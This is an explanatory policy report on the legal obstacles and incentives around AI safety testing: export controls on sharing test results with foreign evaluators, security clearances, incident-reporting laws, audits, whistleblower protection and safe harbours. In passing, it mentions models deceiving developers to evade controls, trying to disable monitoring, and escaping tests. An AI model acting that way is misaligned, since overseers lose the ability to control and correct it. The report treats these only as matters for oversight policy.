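Suppose an auditor in San Francisco tests a model with its safeguards off, and the model writes instructions for producing a pathogen on the US export control list. The auditor wants three colleagues to judge whether the instructions would work. One is Canadian, one is British and one is Indian, and none has a green card.

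The auditor's lawyer would first ask whether the information is already public, because neither regime controls public information. A confidential test transcript usually doesn't qualify, because even a model trained only on public data can combine facts in a way that nobody has published. A score alone, such as six tasks completed out of ten, probably reveals nothing that would help anyone make a pathogen, so the three colleagues could see it, but they could not tell from it whether the instructions were any good.

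If the pathogen is an ordinary dual-use one, the EAR apply. All three can then usually read the transcript without a licence because their countries belong to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The group consists of 42 countries and the European Union, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). Its members include every EU country, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, Türkiye, Ukraine and India, whose membership the Bureau recognised when it moved the country into a more favourable export category. China, Russia, Israel, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa do not belong.

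Two toxins are an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* requires a licence to share the technology for producing them with nationals of any other country, including Canada and Britain.

If the transcript concerns a biological agent modified for military use, the ITAR apply and all three evaluators need a licence. Canada has an exemption from many ITAR licences, and Britain and Australia share another, but both exemptions exclude biological agents and the related technical data. CustomsMobile reproduces the lists of exclusions in *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* and on its page for the Canadian exemption. India has no comparable exemption.

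| Evaluator | Most listed pathogens (EAR) | Two specified toxins (EAR) | Military biological agents (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian, British or Indian | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| South African | Licence, unless an exception applies | Licence | Licence |
| Anyone with a green card | No licence | No licence | No licence |

Licensing rules would treat sharing a nuclear test result with the Indian evaluator differently from sharing it with the other two. Many nuclear items need no licence for members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar forum, but India is not a member.

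Licence Exception GOV may help evaluators from outside the Australia Group if they work for a government. It lets labs share controlled technology, for official use, with a foreign agency that is working with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation. This might help the AI institutes of Singapore and Kenya, which belong to the international testing network although neither country is in the Australia Group. It would not help a South African at a private audit firm.

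Working out which rules apply can also take a long time. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that an expert typically needs hours to decide whether information is controlled. If an audit produced 200 worrying transcripts and each took three hours to classify, one lawyer would need 15 weeks. An auditor with a week of access might withhold every transcript from all foreign colleagues, including the many those colleagues could legally read.

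### How much this obstructs testing

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that export controls may increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign, and a lab's first licence to work with them can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish their tests in weeks. A lab can therefore delay its release until it has a licence, run a weaker test without foreign experts, or include them without a licence and risk civil and criminal penalties.

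Bloomfield and colleagues also note that the EAR prohibit US citizens and residents anywhere in the world from giving support that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. They think the prohibition should not apply to a researcher who gets a model to describe such a weapon while trying to prevent one. But without official confirmation, some researchers may hesitate to run the test.

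The example of the three evaluators suggests that the problem is narrower than it first appears. For most pathogens, the EAR do not stop an auditor from sharing results with experts from allied countries, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be enough for some labs. The serious obstacles arise when the results involve military agents or the two toxins, when the experts come from outside the Australia Group, or when it is unclear which rules apply.

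In a public letter in October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House to remove "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI wanted BIS and the State Department either to authorise exports for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety work in general or to confirm that labs needed no such authorisation, so that vetted staff could run tests without "a lengthy license approval process". The request is good evidence that a leading lab considers the rules a nuisance. But it takes up one bullet point in an 11-page letter that is largely about electricity and manufacturing, and it gives no example of a test that the rules delayed or weakened. Bloomfield and colleagues do not count such cases either.

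It is unclear whether the agencies have since given labs any relief, because they can advise or license a company privately. The public rules changed little in the next few months. In mid-January 2026, the section of the BIS regulations on chemical and biological weapons did not mention AI testing, though an exception would normally appear elsewhere in the regulations. The State Department issued a rule in late December 2025 to ease defence trade with Britain and Australia, but the main changes it listed did not concern AI testing.

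### Why export law also gives labs a reason to test

A lab that releases a model without testing it might break export law on a much larger scale. If the model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the lab may be responsible for the export. Bloomfield and colleagues think this possibility should make companies more careful about testing, if they can test legally.

The risk is real, at least for military technology in general. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested public models from four leading American developers on several categories of military items. According to Just Security, every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the tests do not establish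 how useful it would be.

A company can face civil penalties even if it did not know that its model would release controlled information. But criminal liability generally requires a wilful violation, so a lab that finds a problem and releases the model anyway takes a greater legal risk than one that never looked. The law gives labs no strong incentive to test unless they expect the government to enforce it against those that don't. Neither agency had published authoritative guidance on model outputs when Just Security's article appeared, so a lab might reasonably have doubted that enforcement was likely.

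Labs can reduce the risk to their own foreign staff with a technology control plan, which universities and defence companies already use. A plan would typically include logs of who used an internal model, staff screening and training, and regular checks. It keeps controlled information away from people who lack a licence, but it does not replace the licence they would need to see that information.

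### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export law to AI models themselves. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

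A US company reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

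Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something that would not normally require one. The Commerce Department often sends these letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national.

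The letter cited two legal powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a provision of the Export Administration Regulations that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against people from every country.

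The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the agency lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

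The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but exempted no one from the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned.

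The order was particularly awkward for safety testing. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and the order's wording would have covered the institute's British staff, though it is unclear whether they still had access. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign engineers needed a licence to work on Mythos 5, just when the company most needed people to reproduce and fix the reported flaw. The 26 June exemption would have covered a foreign evaluator at an outside auditor only if the auditor was one of the trusted partners.

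The order also matters for evaluators who work remotely because they cannot get a visa. If the Commerce Department can treat remote use as an export, it could use a single private letter to stop a British evaluator in London from testing an American model. An auditing organization would have no warning and might lose half its team mid-audit.

### Who can see classified tests

To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a work-related reason to see it and a signed non-disclosure agreement. An export licence does not replace any of these. The benchmark for Executive Order 14409 is classified, so only people who meet these conditions can check whether it is any good.

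The US government normally gives security clearances only to US citizens. Green card holders are exempt from the export barrier, but they still normally cannot get a clearance. An agency can give a foreign national with rare expertise limited access to classified material for a particular project, but that access cannot include top secret material or anything the United States would not share with that person's government. Most ordinary federal jobs are also closed to foreign citizens, so an agency that wants a foreign expert usually has to find a special hiring authority or work through a contractor.

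A British official with a British clearance can see American secrets if the US government agrees to share them with Britain, but some documents are marked as not releasable to any foreign national. Britain puts more weight on residence, and normally expects about ten years in the country for its highest common level of vetting. UK AISI can therefore hire a researcher who has just arrived from abroad, but may not be able to show them its most sensitive results.

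Clearances take far longer than export licences. In late 2024, the average wait was about eight months for a new top secret clearance and four and a half months for a secret one, according to government figures. Waits vary with the backlog, and some people get interim access sooner. An auditor who applied for a top secret clearance on the first day of a 30-day testing window and waited the average time would receive it about seven months after the window closed.

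A government agency or a company that already handles classified work has to sponsor auditors for a security clearance, because they cannot apply for themselves. An audit firm that wants to keep classified files needs a separate clearance for the organisation. Officials check whether foreigners own or influence the firm, which could be a problem for a non-profit with foreign donors or board members.

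### Which remedies would help most

Labs and auditors can already apply to BIS or the State Department for multi-year licences, which authorise repeated transfers of specified information to named foreign parties. If an auditor with three foreign evaluators tested six models a year and needed a licence for each person and model, it would file 18 applications a year. With multi-year licences, it might file three, and then none until they expired. But a licence covers only the people and information it lists. The auditor would have to apply again if it hired someone new or if a model showed an unexpected ability, which is often when an auditor most needs an outside expert.

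A narrow exception for safety testing would handle surprises better. Bloomfield and colleagues propose one under each regime for approved organisations. It could be limited to experts from low-risk countries, with staff screening, records open to government inspection, and periodic audits. OpenAI's request was broader, since it mentioned vetted staff but no limit on which countries they could come from. The approval requirement is worth keeping, because if any company could decide what counted as a safety test, the exception could become a way to pass on weapons information.

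Easing the rules for allies has a good precedent. Until December 2023, American companies needed a licence to send any listed pathogen, or the related technology, to an Australia Group country. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved about 1,000 such applications and denied none, according to its *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023). It then dropped the requirement for nearly all such exports. The lack of denials suggests that officials were spending time on low-risk cases, though it does not prove that the licences were useless, because the requirement may have discouraged bad applications. The ITAR exception would matter more now, since the EAR already let most allied experts see most results.

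The State Department has also approved organisations in advance. More than 700 British and Australian entities joined its list of authorised users in just over a year, according to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). A list of qualified AI auditors would be much shorter.

Guaranteed response times would do less. Congress has already told the State Department to decide on licences for Britain, Australia and Canada within 30 days if they relate to an agreement between governments, and within 45 days otherwise. But the statute, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Expedited review of export licenses for exports of advanced technologies*, applies these deadlines only "to the extent practicable". The deadlines also less clearly cover a British evaluator who lives in San Francisco than a company in Britain.

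Even a firm 45-day deadline would be too slow for a 30-day testing window. A commenter asked the State Department to shorten the two limits to 15 and 21 days, but the department declined because Congress had set them. Even a 21-day wait would leave only nine days for testing, and the prepared agency in the earlier example needed 14. Officials can also meet a deadline by sending an application back, though the department told another commenter who raised this worry that it had never had a policy of doing so. Deadlines would help most when an auditor applies before it knows which model it will test.

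Guidance is the easiest remedy for uncertainty about the existing rules. BIS could confirm that genuine safety testing does not count as helping someone build a weapon, and both agencies could publish examples of test results that auditors may share freely. That would require no new exception and might stop cautious lawyers from excluding foreign colleagues unnecessarily.

Sponsoring clearances would let more outside auditors see classified tests. A lab that does classified work could sponsor its own auditor, but the auditor would then have one more thing to lose by writing a harsh report. It would be better for CAISI to sponsor a pool of auditors from several organisations, well before they had a particular model to test. The government could still drop an auditor who embarrassed it, so the programme would need written reasons for removal and a right of appeal.

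Clearance also limits what an auditor can say afterwards. People with access to classified information must keep it secret for life, and many must submit their writing for government review before publishing it. An auditor who discovered that the classified benchmark missed an obvious danger could tell the officials responsible for it, but might not be able to warn a hospital or another lab. Sponsorship would be more useful if officials also had to produce an unclassified summary of each finding within a fixed time. Most foreign experts would still depend on that summary, since sponsorship would do nothing for them.

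## Legal duties and protections that encourage disclosure

Faster agencies and easier visas help only after a lab has decided to share something. The law can change that decision by penalizing labs for withholding information and protecting them when they disclose it.

In the earlier example, every lab with a safety quality below 2c stayed silent, where c is the cost of disclosure. Suppose that the law now requires every lab to disclose, and that regulators catch a silent lab with probability d and fine it F. A lab exactly at the cut-off, t, still does equally well either way:

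t − c = t/2 − dF

This gives t = 2(c − dF), so an expected fine of 0.1 has the same effect as a protection that lowers c by 0.1. If c starts at 0.3, either measure alone cuts the share of silent labs from 60% to 40%, and both together cut it to 20%. Once the expected fine is as large as c, every lab discloses.

### What labs must report

Three laws require labs to report incidents, and a bill in Congress would add a fourth. The table shows the status of each in December 2026.

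| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
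| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day | In committee |

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties to those with revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

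- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways.
- A lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

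If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

These definitions leave out a lot. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and Goyal and colleagues found that it triggered no mandatory report. A dangerous ability that testers discover before release doesn't count as an incident, so the hypothetical lab whose model could break into hospital networks wouldn't have to report it within 15 days.

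SB 53 would require that lab to disclose something about its finding in two other ways. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But the public summary can appear as late as release day, and the lab decides how much detail to include. The lab can also redact trade secrets, though it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

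New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final version in March 2026. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act kept its much shorter 72-hour deadline. The Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department could add requirements beyond those in the law. The penalties in the table come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which predates the March amendments.

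The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and Article 55 requires its provider to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. A lab has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

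The five-day deadline seems to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, although the duty is less clear when a lab has not yet offered the model in Europe. Labs that sign the code also agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but labs that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

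### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July 2026. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would define a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. It counts any theft of weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. A lab would have 72 hours to report an incident from when it had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred, so it could not postpone the deadline by declining to reach a firm conclusion.

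It would also require outside audits. A lab with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Labs with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework is good enough.

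Several provisions address problems with today's audits. The verifier would send each report to the government and the lab at the same time, so the lab could not negotiate over the wording before the government saw it. The report would have to describe any important limit on the verifier's access. If the verifier saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

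The lab would still choose and pay its verifier, but the bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier approved a model that turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. In the earlier example, an unfavourable report cost an auditor $500,000 in expected income. If hiding a problem carried a 5% chance of losing a licence worth $20 million, the expected loss from hiding it would be $1 million, so the auditor would be better off reporting it.

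### State laws on audits

Illinois went further than California or New York in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and describes any important deviations. State officials can see the report, and the company must publish a summary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 would have required similar audits in California, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

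In September 2026 California created rules for AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations by January 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law requires a lab to commission an audit. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

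Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study licensing. A bill could follow in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Illinois requires audits but has no licensing system comparable to California's. California will have qualified auditors but no general requirement to hire them.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

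Suppose a lab with annual turnover of $30 billion finds a problem that would cost it $50 million to disclose. It stays silent for 60 days, with a 10% chance that officials find out. These figures are invented. The penalties are the legal maximums, assuming the silence counts as a single violation under state law.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 |
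| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| FRONTIER Act | $60 million | $6 million |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | $90 million |

Only the EU penalty outweighs the $50 million cost. But the laws mostly require confidential reports, which should cost a lab much less than publication. If telling officials in confidence costs $5 million, the FRONTIER Act's expected penalty of $6 million also outweighs the cost. The state penalties remain far too small to persuade a lab that considers only the fine.

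Labs also obey laws because executives don't want to explain a deliberate violation to a court or to investors, and because a lab that breaks a reporting law may find it harder to argue against a stricter one. Lying is also riskier than saying little, because SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Still, small fines make the chance of detection matter more, and state officials have few ways to discover an incident that happened entirely inside a lab.

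### Confidentiality, whistleblowers and safe harbours

Confidential reporting is the most direct way to reduce the risks of disclosure. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public records law, so competitors and journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal risk summaries to staff who need them. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act.

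Such an exemption doesn't stop an injured person's lawyers from demanding the lab's own test records. Confidentiality also keeps the report from other labs and outside auditors who could use it. California partly addresses this with an annual public summary that combines incidents and removes names, but there are so few large labs that a summary detailed enough to be useful might reveal which one was involved.

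Whistleblower protection helps people other than the lab's managers to disclose, which raises d in the formula, the chance that officials catch a lab that stays silent. If protected employees raised that chance from 10% to 30%, the FRONTIER Act's expected penalty in the example would rise from $6 million to $18 million with the same maximum fine.

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and employees who win a retaliation lawsuit can recover their legal fees. SB 53's protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who found a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

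The protection also covers disclosures only to certain recipients, including the attorney general, federal authorities and managers with power to act. It does not cover an employee who tells an outside auditor or a newspaper, and an auditor's own staff don't qualify because they do not work for the lab. EU whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can also protect contractors and suppliers' staff. But neither system guarantees that a foreign engineer who loses a job will keep a work visa.

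Outside researchers need another kind of protection, because someone who tries to get dangerous answers from a public chatbot without the lab's permission may break its terms of use. The lab can close the researcher's account or sue, and prosecutors might treat some methods as hacking. A safe harbour protects people from legal action if they meet stated conditions, which for AI research might include avoiding harm to users, leaving private data alone, and giving the lab time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

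The United States gives outside researchers some legal protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and research into bias or harmful advice may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for researchers who bypass a model's technical protections. Some labs promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules for reporting security flaws, but a lab can write those rules narrowly or change them.

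A safe harbour must also protect researchers' accounts. If a lab's automated system bans a researcher for sending 50 dangerous prompts, a promise not to sue will not restore the access needed to finish the study. Even a complete safe harbour gives researchers only the access that the public already has, so they may find a weakness in a released model but cannot use that access to discover an incident inside a lab.

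### SB 813 and the trade of certification for protection

SB 813 was originally more ambitious. Its March 2025 version would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

Supporters hoped that companies would accept closer scrutiny in return for protection from lawsuits. A lab that expected to save $20 million in lawsuits might share information even if revealing it cost $10 million. A certifier's plan had to explain how developers would disclose detected risks and incidents to the certifier.

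The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) argued that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to pay for harm they did not cause. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $3 million and would prevent $5 million in expected damages. A lab that has to pay those damages will buy the safeguard, but a lab with immunity will save the $3 million unless its certifier requires the safeguard.

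The certifier may not insist on disclosure, because labs would choose a lenient certifier over a strict one. If protection is worth $20 million to a lab, applying to a strict certifier that approves half of models is worth $10 million on average, while applying to a lenient one that approves 95% is worth $19 million. The committee also noted that certifiers would audit their own independence, and that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

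Under the bill, the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. But revocation would come only after the harm, and the developer would keep its defence for injuries that occurred while the certificate was valid.

In May 2025 legislators weakened the shield to a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer had taken reasonable care (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations*, 2025). An injured person could still win by proving that the developer had not. This version would have kept more of developers' incentive to be careful, but it did not pass that year. Fathom told Axios that it would return with changes to the legal protection (*Bill spotlight*, 2025).

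The law that California enacted in 2026 has no such presumption. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows the successive versions of the bill. Until at least 24 August, the bill kept a weaker provision, which said that an audit performed to an identified standard would be relevant in a lawsuit over harm from AI. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, objected that this could pressure companies into audits that were supposed to be voluntary, but OpenAI, a member of the group, supported the bill.

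The FRONTIER Act moves the protection from the lab to the auditor. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A firm that earned $1 million from an audit could not pay for a $1 billion disaster, so without protection, few competent firms might accept the work. But the immunity also covers careless audits, so the quality of the work would depend on the government's willingness to revoke licences. The lab would remain liable, which avoids the main defect of the original SB 813.

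### What aviation offers as a model

American aviation rewards people for reporting mistakes, regardless of how an auditor judges their work. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

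The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. The FAA pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument, descends below the altitude a controller assigned, and sends NASA a report within ten days. NASA's analysts read the report, alert the FAA if they see an urgent hazard, remove the pilot's name and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that proves when the pilot filed it. They can then add the anonymous report to a public database.

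The FAA may learn about the same mistake from the controller. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot responsible for another violation in the previous five years.
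- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days.

The FAA also promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year recently, and has issued thousands of safety alerts as a result. The total does not show how many people reported only because they had immunity, or how often mistakes occur, because reporting is voluntary.

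An AI version of NASA's reporting system for pilots could collect near misses, such as a model that tried to disable its monitoring and failed. SB 53 excludes many of these because nobody was hurt, yet other labs may learn more from them than from a rare disaster. The FRONTIER Act would cover some of them, but the reports would go to the Commerce Department, whose secretary could then suspend the model. By contrast, pilots were willing to report to NASA because it had no enforcement power.

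Immunity would probably give an AI lab less reason to report an incident than it gives a pilot. Controllers, radar and other crew members often notice a pilot's mistake. If there is a 50% chance that the FAA will discover an error that would cost a pilot $20,000 in lost work, immunity is worth $10,000. A lab may be the only one that knows about its own incident. If there is a 2% chance that officials will discover an error carrying a $1 million fine, immunity from that fine is worth $20,000, which is far less than the lab could lose if customers left.

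Aviation reporting systems also protect individuals, while the AI laws place most duties on companies. An AI engineer who reports a near miss has no government licence to lose and mainly fears their employer. Immunity from government penalties would not protect them from the employer, so a reporting system for AI would need strong protection against dismissal and against lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. Reports would also be harder to anonymise. A report of flying too low could have come from any of thousands of crews, but a report about an agent that escaped from a particular kind of test might point to one lab.

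Despite these differences, the aviation system avoids a weakness in the first version of SB 813. Pilots earn protection by reporting their own mistakes, so an auditor can't attract clients by granting it leniently. A legislature could reduce fines for labs that promptly and fully report accidental incidents, while still letting injured people sue.

### Paperwork and duplicate reports

A reporting duty can produce documents that contain little useful information. SB 53 does not set specific standards for labs' disclosures, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out when it considered the bill. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which can discourage them from promising much. A lab that promises four weeks of outside testing breaks the law if it allows only three, but it is much harder to show that a lab has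 broken a promise to "consider outside testing where appropriate".

The reporting duty may even discourage labs from looking for problems, because SB 53's 15-day deadline starts only when a lab discovers an incident. Anthropic found its models' break-ins at three companies only when it searched old records, and a lab that never searched would have had nothing to report. Dye describes a similar problem, in which a lab avoids a test because it would have to live with the result. Reporting duties therefore work better alongside duties to monitor and test. The FRONTIER Act would let the government set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the Illinois audits should make it harder for a lab to ignore its own promises.

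Those audits could become a paperwork exercise too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge". The first mandatory audits will probably be most useful if they focus on simple facts, such as whether a lab investigated an alarm.

Companies also complain that overlapping rules waste time. The Business Software Alliance fears that California will develop audit standards that differ from international ones. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want "a single, clear national standard", according to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

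Overlapping rules on incident reports may not add much work, because a lab that wrote a good report for the first deadline could reuse most of it for the others. Suppose that in 2027 a lab loses control of a model, which disrupts a hospital's systems in Europe and causes a patient's death. Under the EU code, the lab would have two days to report if the disruption was serious. New York would allow three days and California 15, unless there was still an imminent danger. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the bill text and IRMI, an insurance publisher.

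The delay is more likely to come from lawyers who must decide whether an unclear event meets several definitions. If each review takes two days and one lawyer handles them in turn, three reviews take six days and the lab misses two deadlines. Engineers could also spend those days answering lawyers' questions when they should be containing the model. A lab can avoid some of this by reporting early and correcting the details later, which SB 53 explicitly allows.

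SB 53 lets California accept a federal report in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. The FRONTIER Act would go further and stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and bring cases, so states would keep some power to act if federal officials did not. But they could no longer try stricter rules, which matters because nobody yet knows which rules work best.

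California's first year has produced little public evidence on any of these objections. Its reporting portal is open to labs and the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until January 2027. A count of zero could mean that labs were safe, that incidents went unreported, or that the definition is so narrow that almost nothing qualifies. The count would be easier to interpret if the state also published how many reports it received from the public and how many it rejected for falling outside the definition.

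## Staff exchanges and standing programmes for sharing findings

Laws can oblige a lab to hand over its test results, but officials may need help from someone who knows how the lab got them. Suppose a lab reports that its model scored zero out of 50 on a hacking task. An engineer who worked on the test may know that the model kept misreading one tool's output and succeeds about half the time when the output is formatted differently. Nobody wrote this down because everyone on the team already knew it.

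If asked, a lab could write down some of this context, such as which alarms go off so often that staff ignore them. Skill is harder to put in a report. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. Drawing a hidden ability out of a model may also depend on skill that is hard to write down, because testers have to judge what to try next when an attempt fails.

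Governments need people with these skills to write workable rules as well as to run tests. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) found that American, European and Chinese policies relied on technical tools that did not yet exist, and called for more technical expertise inside government.

### How temporary postings work

In a secondment, an employee works for another organisation for a while and then returns. A fellowship places someone for a fixed term, often with charity funding. A temporary appointment makes the person a government employee until the term ends. The table compares three American schemes with UK AISI, which hires people from labs directly.

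| Scheme | Who pays | Length | What the person may see | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act posting | The agency, the home organisation or both | Typically two years | Whatever the agency's work requires, subject to clearance | Returns to the home organisation |
| US Tech Force | The agency, usually $150,000–$200,000 a year | One to two years | The same, except matters affecting a company the person is on leave from | Leaves or applies for another federal job |
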